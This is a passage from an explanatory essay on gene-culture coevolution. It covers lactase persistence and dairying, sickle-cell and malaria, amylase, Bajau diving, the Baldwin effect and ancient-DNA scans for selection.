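Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) describes a study from that year in which Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues compared American pop songs from 1960 to 2010, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and car models with a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths. In apparent contrast to the previous result, most of the animals changed about as fast as the cultural artefacts. The team attributed the slow change to stabilising forces. Songs vary a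 great deal from year to year but keep returning to an average that moves slowly, perhaps because listeners like only a moderate amount of novelty.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had studied these species hoping to see evolution within decades, and Scientific American reports that the paper describes their rates of evolution as close to the upper limit for organisms. Most also have a new generation about every year. Perreault told Inside Science that the useful comparison is with a species that reproduces as slowly as we do, and that culture evolving as fast as moths supports his own conclusion. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural artefacts changed faster than human biology. He defended the comparison with moths, arguing that a year is a reasonable generation for songs because a song can influence new ones within about that time.

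The studies also used different units. Lambert's team used haldanes, which count change in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ) per generation. Suppose a feature of songs rises by 10% in a generation but songs typically differ from the average by 50%, while finches' beaks grow by 5% and typically differ by 5%. The songs changed about twice as fast in darwins, but the beaks changed five times as fast in haldanes. A varied tradition therefore appears to change more slowly when measured in haldanes. The choice of artefacts matters too. The team had no data on computers or phones, and Leroi expected that computers would have shown very fast change.

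Even years may be the wrong unit for measuring cultural change. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) argues that people in cities with fast communications exchange ideas far more often than people did in the Stone Age, so a modern year contains more opportunities for change. If we counted exchanges instead of years, modern culture would seem to change much more slowly. Frequent exchange also explains why the barbed hook in the earlier example spread so quickly, since the fishers compared hooks every month.

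Some traditions barely change. Perreault mentions that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and that people in northern Asia made small stone blades called microliths for at least 3,000. How long a tradition lasts matters for genetic evolution because genes respond slowly. If a tradition gave an allele a 5% advantage, the allele would go from 1% of the population to only about 4% in 700 years, or 28 generations of 25 years, but would reach 78% in 3,000 years.

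## Milk drinking and lactase persistence: a tradition that changed selection on genes

People have milked animals for about 9,000 years, long enough for even a modest advantage to make a rare allele common. One such allele lets adults digest lactose, the main sugar in milk. Infant mammals make lactase, an enzyme that splits lactose into two smaller sugars that the small intestine can absorb. Most humans, like most other mammals, make much less of it after weaning. Undigested lactose draws water into the gut and feeds bacteria in the large intestine, which can cause pain, wind and diarrhoea. The symptoms depend on the dose, and Stock and Wells (2023) note in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* that adults without lactase can drink modest amounts of milk without trouble.

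Lactase persistence is the continued production of the enzyme lactase into adulthood. The variants responsible lie in a neighbouring gene, in a stretch of DNA that controls the activity of the lactase gene, *LCT*, and they do not alter the enzyme. The main variant in Europe, −13910*T, has the base T instead of C 13,910 bases before the start of *LCT*. It is dominant, so one copy is enough. If 7% of the copies of this stretch of DNA in a population carry the T variant, about 14% of people have at least one such copy and can digest milk as adults. At 70%, the share rises to 91%.

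*Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia* (Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2026) lists five such variants, each of which arose independently. −13915*G is the most common in the Near East, and others occur among herding peoples in East Africa and the Sahel. All five lie within a stretch of about 100 bases. With one copying error per hundred million bases, a population of five million people, each with two copies of this stretch, would produce about ten new mutations in it every generation. Nearly all of these disappear. Chance could occasionally make one common, but mutations with no effect on lactase would become common by chance just as often. The spread of several mutations with the same effect, mostly among peoples with a history of herding, is therefore good evidence of selection, though it does not show what the advantage was.

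### Which came first, milk or the variant?

The usual explanation is that dairying made the lactase persistence variant advantageous. If so, people must have kept herds and used milk before the variant was common, and the variant must have helped only those who drank milk.

According to Stock and Wells, people in the Fertile Crescent were managing cattle, sheep and goats by about 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists date milk use by looking for fats that soaked into cooking pots. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) compiled 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites and identified milk fat by its carbon isotopes. The oldest milk residues come from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC. The first farmers then took dairying into most of Europe, although milk fat is largely absent from early pots in Greece and scarce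 in parts of Germany. *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* reports that 87 early vessels from Saxony and Bavaria yielded one dairy residue, on a strainer.

The variant appears much later than the first milk residues. Evershed and colleagues also assembled DNA from about 1,800 ancient people in Europe and Asia. The earliest carrier they found dates to between 4700 and 4600 BC, and the variant did not become common enough to show up regularly until about 2000 BC, at least 4,000 years after the first milk residues. Even the early carriers are uncertain, because DNA decay after death often makes a C look like a T, the same change that defines the variant. Antonosyan and colleagues rechecked a carrier reported from Ukraine at about 4000 BC and found that the result rested on a single fragment of DNA. The oldest carrier they could confirm lived in what is now the Czech Republic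 between 3000 and 2000 BC. If other early cases are also errors, the gap between the first milk residues and the variant is even longer.

These dates rule out the idea that Europe's first dairy farmers took up milk because they could already digest it, but they don't show when selection began. If the T variant started at one copy in 10,000 and each copy gave a 3% advantage, it would need about 154 generations, or 3,800 years, to reach 1%. Researchers would probably miss it in small samples from that period.

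The residues also don't show how people consumed the milk. Cheese and fresh milk leave the same fat, but cheesemakers drain off most of the lactose with the whey, and the bacteria in yogurt consume some of it. *Earliest expansion of animal husbandry beyond the Mediterranean zone in the sixth millennium BC* argues that the first Balkan farmers must have processed most of their milk promptly, because it would have spoiled within hours in summer and almost none of them could have digested large amounts of it fresh. Stock and Wells regard whey protein in roughly 5,000-year-old tooth tartar from northern Europe as the earliest evidence that people drank milk directly.

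### How fast the variant spread

Around 1250 BC, men fought a large battle in the Tollense valley in northern Germany. In *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, Burger, Link and colleagues (2020) analysed DNA from 14 of the dead and estimated that 7.1% of the copies in this group were the T variant. They compared this with results from other ancient remains.

| Place | Date | People sampled | Share of copies with the variant |
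|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European steppe | 4000–2000 BC | 37 | 0% |
| Mokrin, Serbia | 2150–1750 BC | 18 | 5% |
| Tollense, Germany | about 1250 BC | 14 | 7% |
| Lichtenstein Cave, Germany | 1050–750 BC | 34 | 29% |
| Kivutkalns, Latvia | 780–610 BC | 8 | 58% |
| Bavaria, Germany | about AD 450 | 21 | 52% |

The samples are small and come from different places, and many of the people at Mokrin and in the cave were close relatives, so the table does not trace a single population over time. But the increase is too large to dismiss. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Lactose tolerance spread throughout Europe in only a few thousand years* quotes Joachim Burger's figure that about 90% of people around Tollense can digest milk today.

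In the log-odds method from earlier, going from 7% to 70% is an increase of 3.43. If each copy adds 3% to fitness, this takes about 115 generations, or roughly 2,900 years. Burger and colleagues allowed 130 generations between the battle and the present, and used a modern sample of Americans of northern and western European descent, in which 75% of copies are the T variant. They estimated a selection coefficient of 6%, which is the advantage of people with two copies over people with none, so it matches the 3% per copy above.

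If the variant is dominant, so that one copy gives the full 6% advantage, it spreads faster while it is rare, since nearly all its carriers have only one copy. It then slows down, because most of the remaining C alleles are in people who also have a T and can digest milk. Going from 7% to 70% takes just under 100 generations, but going from 70% to 99% takes about 1,800, compared with 125 if each copy adds equally. This may explain why the variant's frequency has changed little in some places since the Middle Ages. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* found that 72% of a medieval German sample could digest milk, close to the 71–80% in Germany and Austria today. Burger and colleagues point out that selection could have continued throughout that time with little visible effect.

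With only 14 people sampled, the frequency at Tollense could have been from 1% to about 24%. Even at 24%, reaching 75% in 130 generations would require a selection coefficient of about 3.5%. Evershed and colleagues, who fitted a single constant rate to all their regions and periods, obtained only 1.1–1.7%. Selection may have been stronger in northern Europe than elsewhere, or stronger after the Bronze Age than before it.

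### Chance and migration

Drift could also have made the variant common, for instance if a few settlers happened to carry it and then had many descendants (a founder effect). A variant can also spread this way at the edge of an expanding population, where a few families supply most of the next wave of migrants. On this view, dairying and the variant coincided in northern Europe by chance.

But drift and migration affect the whole genome, whereas selection on lactase affects one small part of it. Burger and colleagues found that the people of Tollense were otherwise genetically similar to people in the region today. They tested 443 sites in the genome for signs of selection since the battle. Their main method found only the lactase variant and a nearby variant that people nearly always inherit with it, and a second method also found one in an immune gene. A founder effect strong enough to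 take the lactase variant from 7% to 75% should have caused large changes at many other sites.

Some researchers had proposed that the variant arrived in Europe about 5,000 years ago with migrants from the steppe north of the Black Sea. One earlier study estimated its frequency at about 25% among Bronze Age steppe people, but it had used modern genomes to fill in missing ancient DNA, which is unreliable near a gene that has recently undergone strong selection. Burger and colleagues tested 37 steppe people directly and found no copies of the variant. Even at a true frequency of 5.4%, another published estimate for people with steppe ancestry, the chance of finding none in 74 chromosomes would be below 2%. Migrants may still have brought a few copies, but selection would have to explain most of the variant's later increase.

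### What was the advantage?

Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, considered it unlikely that the variant would help anyone who had no fresh milk, since lactase has little other function in an adult's gut. Evershed and colleagues tested whether selection was therefore stronger where people used more milk, using a model in which the strength of selection rose and fell with the share of pots containing milk fat. This model predicted the ancient DNA no better than one in which selection was constant across places and times.

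They also looked for benefits in the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Among some 337,000 unrelated participants of similar ancestry, they found no meaningful effect of the variant on the number of children, the risk of death, bone density or vitamin D. The variant also had little effect on milk drinking, since about 92% of the people without it still mainly used fresh cow's milk. These results count against a large benefit for healthy, well-fed people, but few people in modern Britain face the dangers of prehistoric life.

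Evershed and colleagues therefore proposed that milk was harmful to people without lactase mainly when they were starving or ill. In a famine, people who normally made cheese might drink fresh milk because they had nothing else, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is already malnourished. Infections, which became more common as people lived closer together and with animals, could make fluid loss from diarrhoea dangerous in ordinary years too. Rare disasters can produce strong selection. If a famine struck one generation in ten and carriers of a variant were 30% more likely to survive it, the variant's odds would grow on average as fast as under a steady advantage of about 2.7% per generation.

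To test these ideas, the team used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate how far populations rose and fell, as a stand-in for famine, and how densely people lived, as a stand-in for infection. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. The first figure is only about 2.4 times the second, so the data hardly distinguish famine from disease. They also don't exclude other causes, since a model based on sunlight did better than constant selection too.

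An older hypothesis is that milk was especially valuable in the dark north because it is rich in calcium. Skin needs sunlight to make vitamin D, and the body needs vitamin D to absorb calcium, so people who get little sunlight absorb less calcium from their food. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* supports this hypothesis by noting that selection also acted on genes related to vitamin D in the same period. But the hypothesis cannot explain lactase persistence in sunny places like Arabia and East Africa, where milk may have been more useful as a relatively clean drink.

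The milk-use model's poor performance is also weaker evidence against the dairying hypothesis than it looks. A village that made all its milk into cheese would leave similar fats in its pots to a village that drank its milk fresh, but would take in much less lactose. The test therefore shows that selection did not track the amount of dairying, but cannot show whether it tracked the amount of fresh milk people drank.

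The advantage may instead have had nothing to do with milk. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal that selection favoured immune genes close to *LCT*. Such selection could have contributed to the spread of lactase persistence in Europe, but it poorly explains the worldwide pattern. The five variants arose separately, on different copies of the chromosome, so a useful immune variant would have had to sit beside each of them.

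### How long the tradition has to last

In 1989 Marcus Feldman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the spread of lactase persistence and milk drinking together. In their model, children tend to follow their parents in drinking milk or not, and the gene variant for lactase persistence raises fitness only in milk drinkers. They found that the variant could become common within about 300 generations if nearly all the children of milk drinkers also drank milk. If many of those children did not, the variant needed implausibly strong selection to spread.

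A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose everyone drinks milk at first, 7% of copies are the T variant, and each copy gives a milk drinker a 3% advantage. If the tradition never weakens, the variant reaches 70% after about 115 generations. If 1% of milk drinkers' children give up milk in each generation and no one takes it up again, only about a third of people still drink milk by then, and the variant has reached 37%. If 5% give it up, the variant never gets much above 12%. Unlike the model, this calculation ignores the fact that people with the variant have more children and so pass on milk drinking to more of them.

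A child whose parents gave up milk could still take up drinking it from neighbours, so the tradition would be more durable than any one family's habits. Copying neighbours could also end the tradition quickly.

Feldman returned to the subject with Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) in *Not by Selection Alone*. They suggest that a model with only two traits, milk use and the genetic variant for lactase persistence, may be too simple, because some peoples seem to have adapted by changing the milk instead of their genes.

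### Dairy without the variant

Central Asian herders depend heavily on dairy products, yet few of them have the variant. According to *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, its frequency over the last 3,000 years averaged 31% in Europe but only 6% in Central Asia. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, notes that dairying is also widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactase persistence has never been common. Fermentation may explain this. A family can learn to make yogurt within days, while the variant takes thousands of years to spread. Once people ferment most of their milk, the variant gives them less of an advantage. Gut bacteria that break down lactose might also help.

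Fermentation could explain some of the differences within Europe too. Stock and Wells point out that milk ferments more slowly in cold climates, so northerners may have drunk more of it fresh, especially where crops often failed. They add that lactase persistence tends to be common in northern, high-altitude or drought-prone places, where milk could keep people alive after a bad harvest.

Kerdoncuff and colleagues examined about 8,000 present-day and ancient genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. People eat dairy products almost everywhere in South Asia, but the frequency of the lactase persistence variant ranges from over 25% in North India and Pakistan to under 5% in South India. This frequency closely follows the share of ancestry from steppe herders who arrived about 3,500 years ago. The researchers conclude that migration rather than selection explains the variant's frequency in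 most groups.

Their own figures make this hard to accept in full. People in North India and Pakistan have about 22% steppe ancestry, and only 11% of copies in the ancient steppe sample were the T variant. Mixing alone would give a frequency of about 2.4%, a tenth of what they found. Either the variant was far more common among the migrants than in the steppe sample, or selection raised its frequency in most of the north and not only among herders. The match with ancestry fits either explanation, because groups that started with more copies would still have more after selection had acted on all of them.

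The T variant is unusually common among the Toda, buffalo herders in South India (61% of copies), and the Gujjar, cattle and buffalo herders in Pakistan (67.5%). Both groups have much more steppe DNA around *LCT* than in the rest of their genomes. Kerdoncuff and colleagues estimate selection coefficients of 4.7% for the Toda and 3.3% for the Gujjar, assuming that each copy of the variant adds the same advantage and that almost all their steppe ancestors' copies were T. If only 11% of those ancestral copies were T, the estimate for the Toda would be about 8%. Drift is a particular concern for the Toda, who descend from a small number of founders about 530 years ago, but in simulations of each group's history it almost never produced frequencies this high.

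These groups are some of the best evidence that how people live affects selection on lactase, because their neighbours face similar famines and diseases and also eat dairy products. The difference could come from how much fresh milk they drink. The Toda drink fresh milk but also make yogurt, buttermilk and cheese, and nobody has yet compared their lactose intake with their neighbours'.

Armenia is a useful comparison because migration has changed its population relatively little in over 6,000 years. Antonosyan and colleagues looked for milk proteins in tooth tartar from 77 people who lived there between the Late Neolithic and the Middle Ages. They found them in about a quarter of the 60 well-preserved samples, and the oldest sample with milk proteins was from the Middle Bronze Age. Yet the lactase persistence variant had a frequency of only 6–8% in 158 modern Armenians. Antonosyan and colleagues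 suggest that Armenians had little need of the variant because they ferment much of their milk, for instance into the yogurt *matsun*.

The variant could also be rare in Armenians because it began to spread late. The earliest confirmed Armenian carrier lived between 680 and 550 BC. If the variant's frequency was 1% then and each copy gave a 2% advantage, it would have reached only about 7% by now. Its low frequency is therefore compatible with either no selection or fairly strong selection. More ancient DNA could distinguish between them, because selection would have raised the frequency steadily over the last 2,600 years.

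Dairying thus seems to have changed selection on lactase in some places and not in others, probably depending on how people consumed the milk. Coevolution in the strict sense also requires that the variant changed dairying, and there is much less evidence for that. Evershed and colleagues found that in Britain and western France the share of pots with milk fat slowly declined over the millennia in which the variant became common, although people might have been expected to produce more milk if it became more valuable once adults could digest it. People there may still have drunk more of their milk fresh, which milk fat in pots would not show.

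## Other traditions that may have changed selection, and how to test such claims

Researchers have linked many traditions besides milk drinking to genetic change. As with food taboos, people can easily think of a benefit after the fact, so such claims need a test that they could fail. A reasonable test has four parts. The tradition must be older than the genetic change. The variant must have a known effect on the body. That effect must help people who follow the tradition more than people who don't. Drift and migration must be poor explanations for the change.

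The genetic change here is the variant's rise in frequency. The mutation may be much older, since a variant can stay rare for thousands of years before a tradition makes it useful. Lactase persistence mostly passes this test, but nobody has shown how closely its advantage depended on drinking fresh milk.

### Yam fields and sickle cells

The sickle-cell variant alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. People with two copies develop sickle-cell disease, which usually kills in childhood without treatment. People with one copy are mostly healthy, and their risk of severe malaria is 80–90% lower. Selection therefore holds the variant at an intermediate frequency. Suppose malaria lowers the fitness of people without the variant by 15%, compared with people who have one copy, and people with two copies leave no children. The variant stops spreading when it makes up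 0.15/(0.15 + 1), or 13%, of all copies of the gene. About 23% of people then have one copy, and 1.7% are born with the disease.

In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone argued that farming had made malaria common enough in West Africa for this to happen. The mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, which carries malaria, breeds best in sunlit pools, which are rare on the floor of a dense forest. When farmers cleared forest to plant yams and other crops, rain collected on open ground near their villages. The villages also held enough people for the parasite to keep passing from person to person.

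The evidence that malaria favoured the variant is very strong. The protection is large and well documented, and the variant is common in once-malarial parts of Greece, Arabia and India as well as Africa, a pattern unlikely to result from drift. The evidence that farming was responsible for the malaria is weaker. William Durham reported in 1991 that the variant was more common among West African yam growers than among neighbours who grew other crops. But yams and mosquitoes both need plenty of rain, so the difference may come from the climate.

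The mutation may also be older than farming. In 2018 Daniel Shriner and Charles Rotimi put its age at about 7,300 years, but a year later Guillaume Laval and colleagues estimated 22,000. If the older date is right, malaria was already a danger to some African hunter-gatherers, and clearing the forest made it worse.

### Starch, diving and whales

Amylase is an enzyme in saliva and the pancreas that breaks down starch into sugars. Other great apes have two copies of the salivary amylase gene, one from each parent. *Precision nutrition across climates* (Pathak, Kolesnikova and colleagues, 2025) reports that humans have between 2 and 15. People with more copies have more amylase in their saliva, and copy numbers tend to be higher in peoples who eat a lot of starch than in those who live by fishing, hunting or herding.

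Extra copies are far older than farming. One version of the chromosome with three copies may date back 800,000 years. In 2024 two teams used ancient DNA to date the spread of high copy numbers. Feyza Yilmaz and colleagues found that versions with more than three copies had spread among European farmers over the past 4,000 years. Davide Bolognini and colleagues, using 533 ancient genomes, found that versions with extra copies had been spreading in western Eurasia for 12,000 years. Both dates are compatible with an effect of farming, but an increase that began only 4,000 years ago would be a slow response, since farming had reached Britain by about 6,000 years ago.

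It is less clear how the extra copies helped. People with few copies can still digest bread, because the pancreas makes amylase too. Some studies have linked high copy numbers to a lower risk of obesity, but others have found no link, and obesity must have been rare among early farmers. Migrating farmers may also have brought some of the extra copies with them.

The Bajau of South-East Asia traditionally live by diving for fish and shellfish while holding their breath. During a dive, the spleen contracts and releases stored red blood cells, which supply extra oxygen. In 2018 Melissa Ilardo and colleagues reported that the Bajau they examined in Indonesia had spleens about 50% larger than those of the Saluan, a neighbouring farming people. Bajau who did not dive had large spleens too, so practice cannot explain the difference. The team also found that variants of a gene called *PDE10A*, which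 they associated with spleen size, were more common in the Bajau than one would expect from the history of the two peoples.

The timing is uncertain. The Bajau way of life is at least 1,000 years old, but 1,000 years is only about 40 generations. In that time, a variant that started at a frequency of 5% would have reached only about 27%, even if each copy gave a 5% advantage. Either the advantage was very large or the ancestors of the Bajau were diving much earlier. The study also didn't show that people with larger spleens had more surviving children. The blog post *Where are the recent selective sweeps?* argues that adaptations like the Bajau's attract attention because they are exceptionally rare, so we shouldn't generalise from them.

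Killer whales learn from their families what to hunt and how. Some groups eat fish and others eat seals, sometimes in the same waters, and the groups seldom interbreed. Whitehead and colleagues discuss these whales in *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*. In 2016 Andrew Foote and colleagues compared the genomes of five types of killer whale, which had diverged within the past 250,000 years, and found differences in genes that may affect digestion. But each type descended from a few founders, so many of the differences may be due to drift. Calves also get both their genes and their hunting habits from their family, so it is hard to tell whether a habit came before a genetic difference.

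| Case | Tradition came first? | Known effect? | Advantage depends on tradition? | Drift and migration unlikely? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle-cell variant and forest clearing | Perhaps | Yes | On malaria, yes; on clearing, perhaps | Yes | Strong for malaria, moderate for farming |
| Amylase copies and starch | Yes, for the recent increase | More enzyme, unclear benefit | Probably | Partly | Moderate |
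| Bajau spleens and diving | Unknown | Probably | Plausible but untested | Partly | Promising |
| Killer whale diets | Unknown | No | Unknown | No | Weak |

### Traditions that shield genes

In niche construction, an organism alters its surroundings in ways that change selection on itself or its descendants. Beaver dams are one example, and forest clearing would be another if Livingstone was right. The changed environment can affect even people who never took up the tradition. For example, a hunter who lived near a yam field could catch malaria from its mosquitoes.

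A tradition can also shield genes from selection by making the differences between variants matter less. Dark skin protects against strong sunlight, while light skin lets the body make more vitamin D where sunlight is weak. Clothing reduces the need for dark skin, and the vitamin D in a diet rich in fish reduces the need for light skin. Kasser and colleagues suggest that this may be why Inuit often tan strongly despite living so far north. The first farmers had little vitamin D in their food, so farming may have strengthened selection for light skin. If fish did shield the Inuit, the genes that affect their skin colour should now be more varied, and should have started to diversify when the diet changed. Kasser and colleagues say these questions remain unanswered.

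Pathak and colleagues propose a less convincing case of shielding. One variant of the gene *ADH1B* speeds up the first step in breaking down alcohol and may protect against alcoholism. It is rarer in India than in western or eastern Asia, and they suggest that religious abstinence weakened selection for it. But much of western Asia is Muslim, and Islam forbids alcohol too. Also, unless the variant had some disadvantage, abstinence would only leave its frequency to drift, not reduce it.

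### The Baldwin effect

Learning can shield genes from selection too, because an animal that can learn a skill doesn't need to be born with it. Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, call this the hiding effect and contrast it with the Baldwin effect, in which learning speeds up genetic evolution. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this second effect in 1896. If animals survive by learning a skill, those born with part of it can learn the rest sooner and may leave more offspring. Over many generations the skill can become partly or wholly innate. This is not Lamarckian inheritance, because what an animal learns doesn't change its genes.

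Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect in 1987. Each of their 1,000 organisms had 20 genes, which set 20 switches in its brain. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of settings was useful. An organism with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none.

Without learning, selection would almost never have a fitter organism to favour. A population of 1,000 random organisms would contain the right combination about once in 1,000 generations. The organism that had it would then mate with one that shared only about ten of its settings. Their offspring would have an even chance of inheriting the wrong setting at each of the other ten sites, so only about one in 1,000 would inherit the whole combination.

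Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave a switch open. At the start, each gene had a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong, and a 50% chance of being open. During its life, an organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches and stopped if it found the right combination. Its fitness was 1 + 19*n*/1,000, where *n* was the number of tries it had left. An organism with any wrong genes could never succeed, and only about three of the first 1,000 organisms had no wrong genes. Each of these would typically have 13 open switches and about an 11% chance of success.

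The formula gives the average fitness of organisms whose other switches are all correct.

| Open switches | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Each additional correct gene halves the number of combinations left to search, so it raises fitness even when learning must still set many switches. With learning, fitness therefore rises gradually toward the correct combination instead of jumping only when every gene is correct. In the simulation, correct genes spread and wrong ones had nearly disappeared within 50 generations.

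But the slope is nearly flat at the top. Going from ten open switches to eight almost doubles fitness, while going from one to none adds only 0.2%. With that advantage, a correct gene would take about 2,300 generations to go from 50% to 99%, and in a population of 1,000 it could easily disappear by chance first. So learning speeds up the early stages of genetic evolution but slows down the last.

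After 50 generations nearly half the switches were still open, which Hinton and Nowlan attributed to this weak selection. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same formula an organism with nine open switches would gain about 30% in fitness from closing one. Inman Harvey argued in 1993 that chance was largely responsible. The later population descended from a few early successes, so at some sites every organism had inherited an open switch, and the simulation had no mutation that could close it.

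Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also learned alone. If they could copy the solution from a neighbour in a few tries, an organism with ten open switches would do almost as well as one with none, and selection for fewer open switches would largely disappear. Traditions may therefore shield genes from selection more than individual learning does.

Shielding can be difficult to recognise, even in a simulation. When Marriott and Chebib let their simulated agents learn from one another, the agents' genes seemed to evolve more slowly, but only because the agents had begun to breed later and each generation took about twice as long. Per generation, their genes evolved slightly faster than those of agents that couldn't learn.

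### Scans of ancient genomes

Researchers who start from a promising tradition may overlook the traditions that had no genetic effect. They can avoid this by starting with a genome-wide scan for variants whose frequencies changed unexpectedly, and then looking for explanations.

*1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* compares 1,291 people from three periods of change. It treats each population as a mixture of earlier ones. Middle and late Neolithic farmers, for example, had about 16% of their ancestry from European hunter-gatherers and 84% from Anatolian farmers. If a variant had a frequency of 50% in the hunter-gatherers and 10% in the Anatolian farmers, mixing alone would give the later farmers a frequency of 16.4%. A much higher or lower frequency would suggest selection.

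The scan found 25 regions of the genome that departed from such expectations. Several of the Neolithic regions contain genes related to body weight, insulin or immunity, which the researchers connect with starchy diets and diseases from livestock. These connections are tentative because the genes have several effects and the scan doesn't show which one mattered. The most recent group is also small, with 145 people mainly from Britain, so it may not represent Europe as a whole.

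Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and 6,438 modern ones. They measured how closely everyone was related, rather than modelling particular mixtures, and then tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict their variants beyond what relatedness predicted. Without this correction for relatedness, the evidence of selection on variants associated with height seemed overwhelming, but it disappeared once the correction was applied.

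They found 479 regions with strong evidence of directional selection, which keeps pushing a variant's frequency in the same direction. The typical selection coefficient was a little under 1%. They confirmed only 18 of 38 regions that earlier scans had reported outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes. Most of the other 20 seemed to result from population mixture that the earlier methods had not fully corrected for.

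The number of regions depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. The uncorrected test produced far too many strong signals, so Akbari and colleagues calibrated it against studies of living people. Variants with stronger signals of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait, until that likelihood levelled off. The researchers inferred that nearly all signals beyond that point were real. With a looser threshold, at which they expected half the signals to be false, they counted 7,689 regions outside HLA and inferred at least 3,800 real cases.

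Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 31 signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe, in 7,244 people from five parts of the world. They conclude that differences in thresholds explain most of the disagreement between European scans. In simulations of Europe, their method detected only about half the variants with a 2% advantage. They think that many weaker cases exist, but that it is still unclear how accurately anyone can identify them.

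Even a real signal of selection may be unrelated to the obvious tradition. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, a harmful reaction to gluten, rose from almost 0% to about 20% frequency in the last 4,000 years. Europeans had already been eating wheat for millennia by then, so the start of farming doesn't explain the increase well. The researchers suspect that the variant protected against some infection.

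Selection on *FADS1*, a gene that helps the body make certain fatty acids, is a better candidate for an effect of farming. Colbran and colleagues detected selection for the same version of the gene in Europe and East Asia, where people developed agriculture independently, and this version may help people who eat mostly plants. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* also finds evidence of this selection in Europe, but warns that scans of its kind can misjudge the strength or even the direction of selection. In East Asia, however, selection seems to have strengthened only in the last 100 generations, long after farming began there.

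In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks takes Akbari and colleagues' results as confirmation of his model that human evolution has accelerated. Akbari and colleagues do think that selection intensified as people's lives changed, partly because selection on immune traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. Also, if so many variants had been under constant selection for tens of thousands of years, populations should differ completely at many more sites than they do. But selection that often changed direction would also explain the shortage of such sites. For example, a variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%.

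### Drift, migration and mating

Directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the changes in allele frequency that Akbari and colleagues measured. Simon and Coop (2024) had already concluded in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* that migration and mixing were the main causes of such changes in Europe over the past 5,000 years. Kasser and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who consider only selection will miss much of culture's influence on genes.

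Culture affects genetic drift by changing population size. Farming, for example, weakened drift by feeding more people. In a breeding population of 1,000, chance typically shifts the frequency of a variant at 50% by about 1.1 percentage points in a generation, compared with about 0.1 points in a breeding population of 100,000.

A tradition can also spread the genes of the families that practise it. Female killer whales and sperm whales stay with their mothers, and both species have unusually little variety in mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. Whitehead proposed in 1998 that families with better traditions had more surviving calves, so their mitochondrial DNA became common even though it gave no advantage. The red cap in the fishing village spread similarly with the barbed hook. But a past fall in the number of whales could also have reduced the variety.

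Marriage customs may also affect genes. If people prefer partners who resemble them, variants for the same trait come together more often in their children. Kasser and colleagues mention this kind of mating only as a possible further mechanism. They have no clear example of it in humans, and their best evidence concerns migration.

People on islands off the eastern tip of New Guinea exchange shell necklaces and armbands in a network called the Kula ring. Men traditionally made most of the voyages. Van Oven and colleagues found that Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, were similar across the participating islands, while mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother, differed more between them. This suggests that the voyagers left children along the route. Marriage customs are unlikely to explain the pattern, because women usually moved to their husbands' homes in the few societies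 there whose customs were recorded, and that should produce the opposite result.

Liu and colleagues later studied the genomes of 192 people from the region and found more shared ancestry among the Kula islands than among those outside the ring. But some of this shared ancestry seems to be thousands of years old, much older than the archaeological evidence for the Kula. The exchange may have grown out of an earlier trading network, or people may have chosen partners on islands where they already had relatives.

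## When cultural success and genetic fitness diverge

Whether a tradition can spread while reducing its followers' number of children depends on its cultural fitness, which is the number of people who take it up from each existing follower. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, define this exactly with the Price equation. They count learners instead of offspring, and weight each learner by how much the person influenced them. If a woman has four children who each learn half of what they know about cooking from her, her cultural fitness as a cook is 2. If her childless aunt taught each of twelve village children a quarter of what they know about cooking, the aunt's cultural fitness is 3.

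Culture raises genetic fitness only under certain conditions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes a hypothetical trait, doing whatever leads to the most surviving children in a given environment. By the Price equation, this trait becomes more common if people who have more of it also influence more learners, or if learners tend to modify what they copy toward it. Neither condition has to hold. Villagers, for example, may copy a childless singer more than a farmer with eight children.

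### A practice that reduces the number of children

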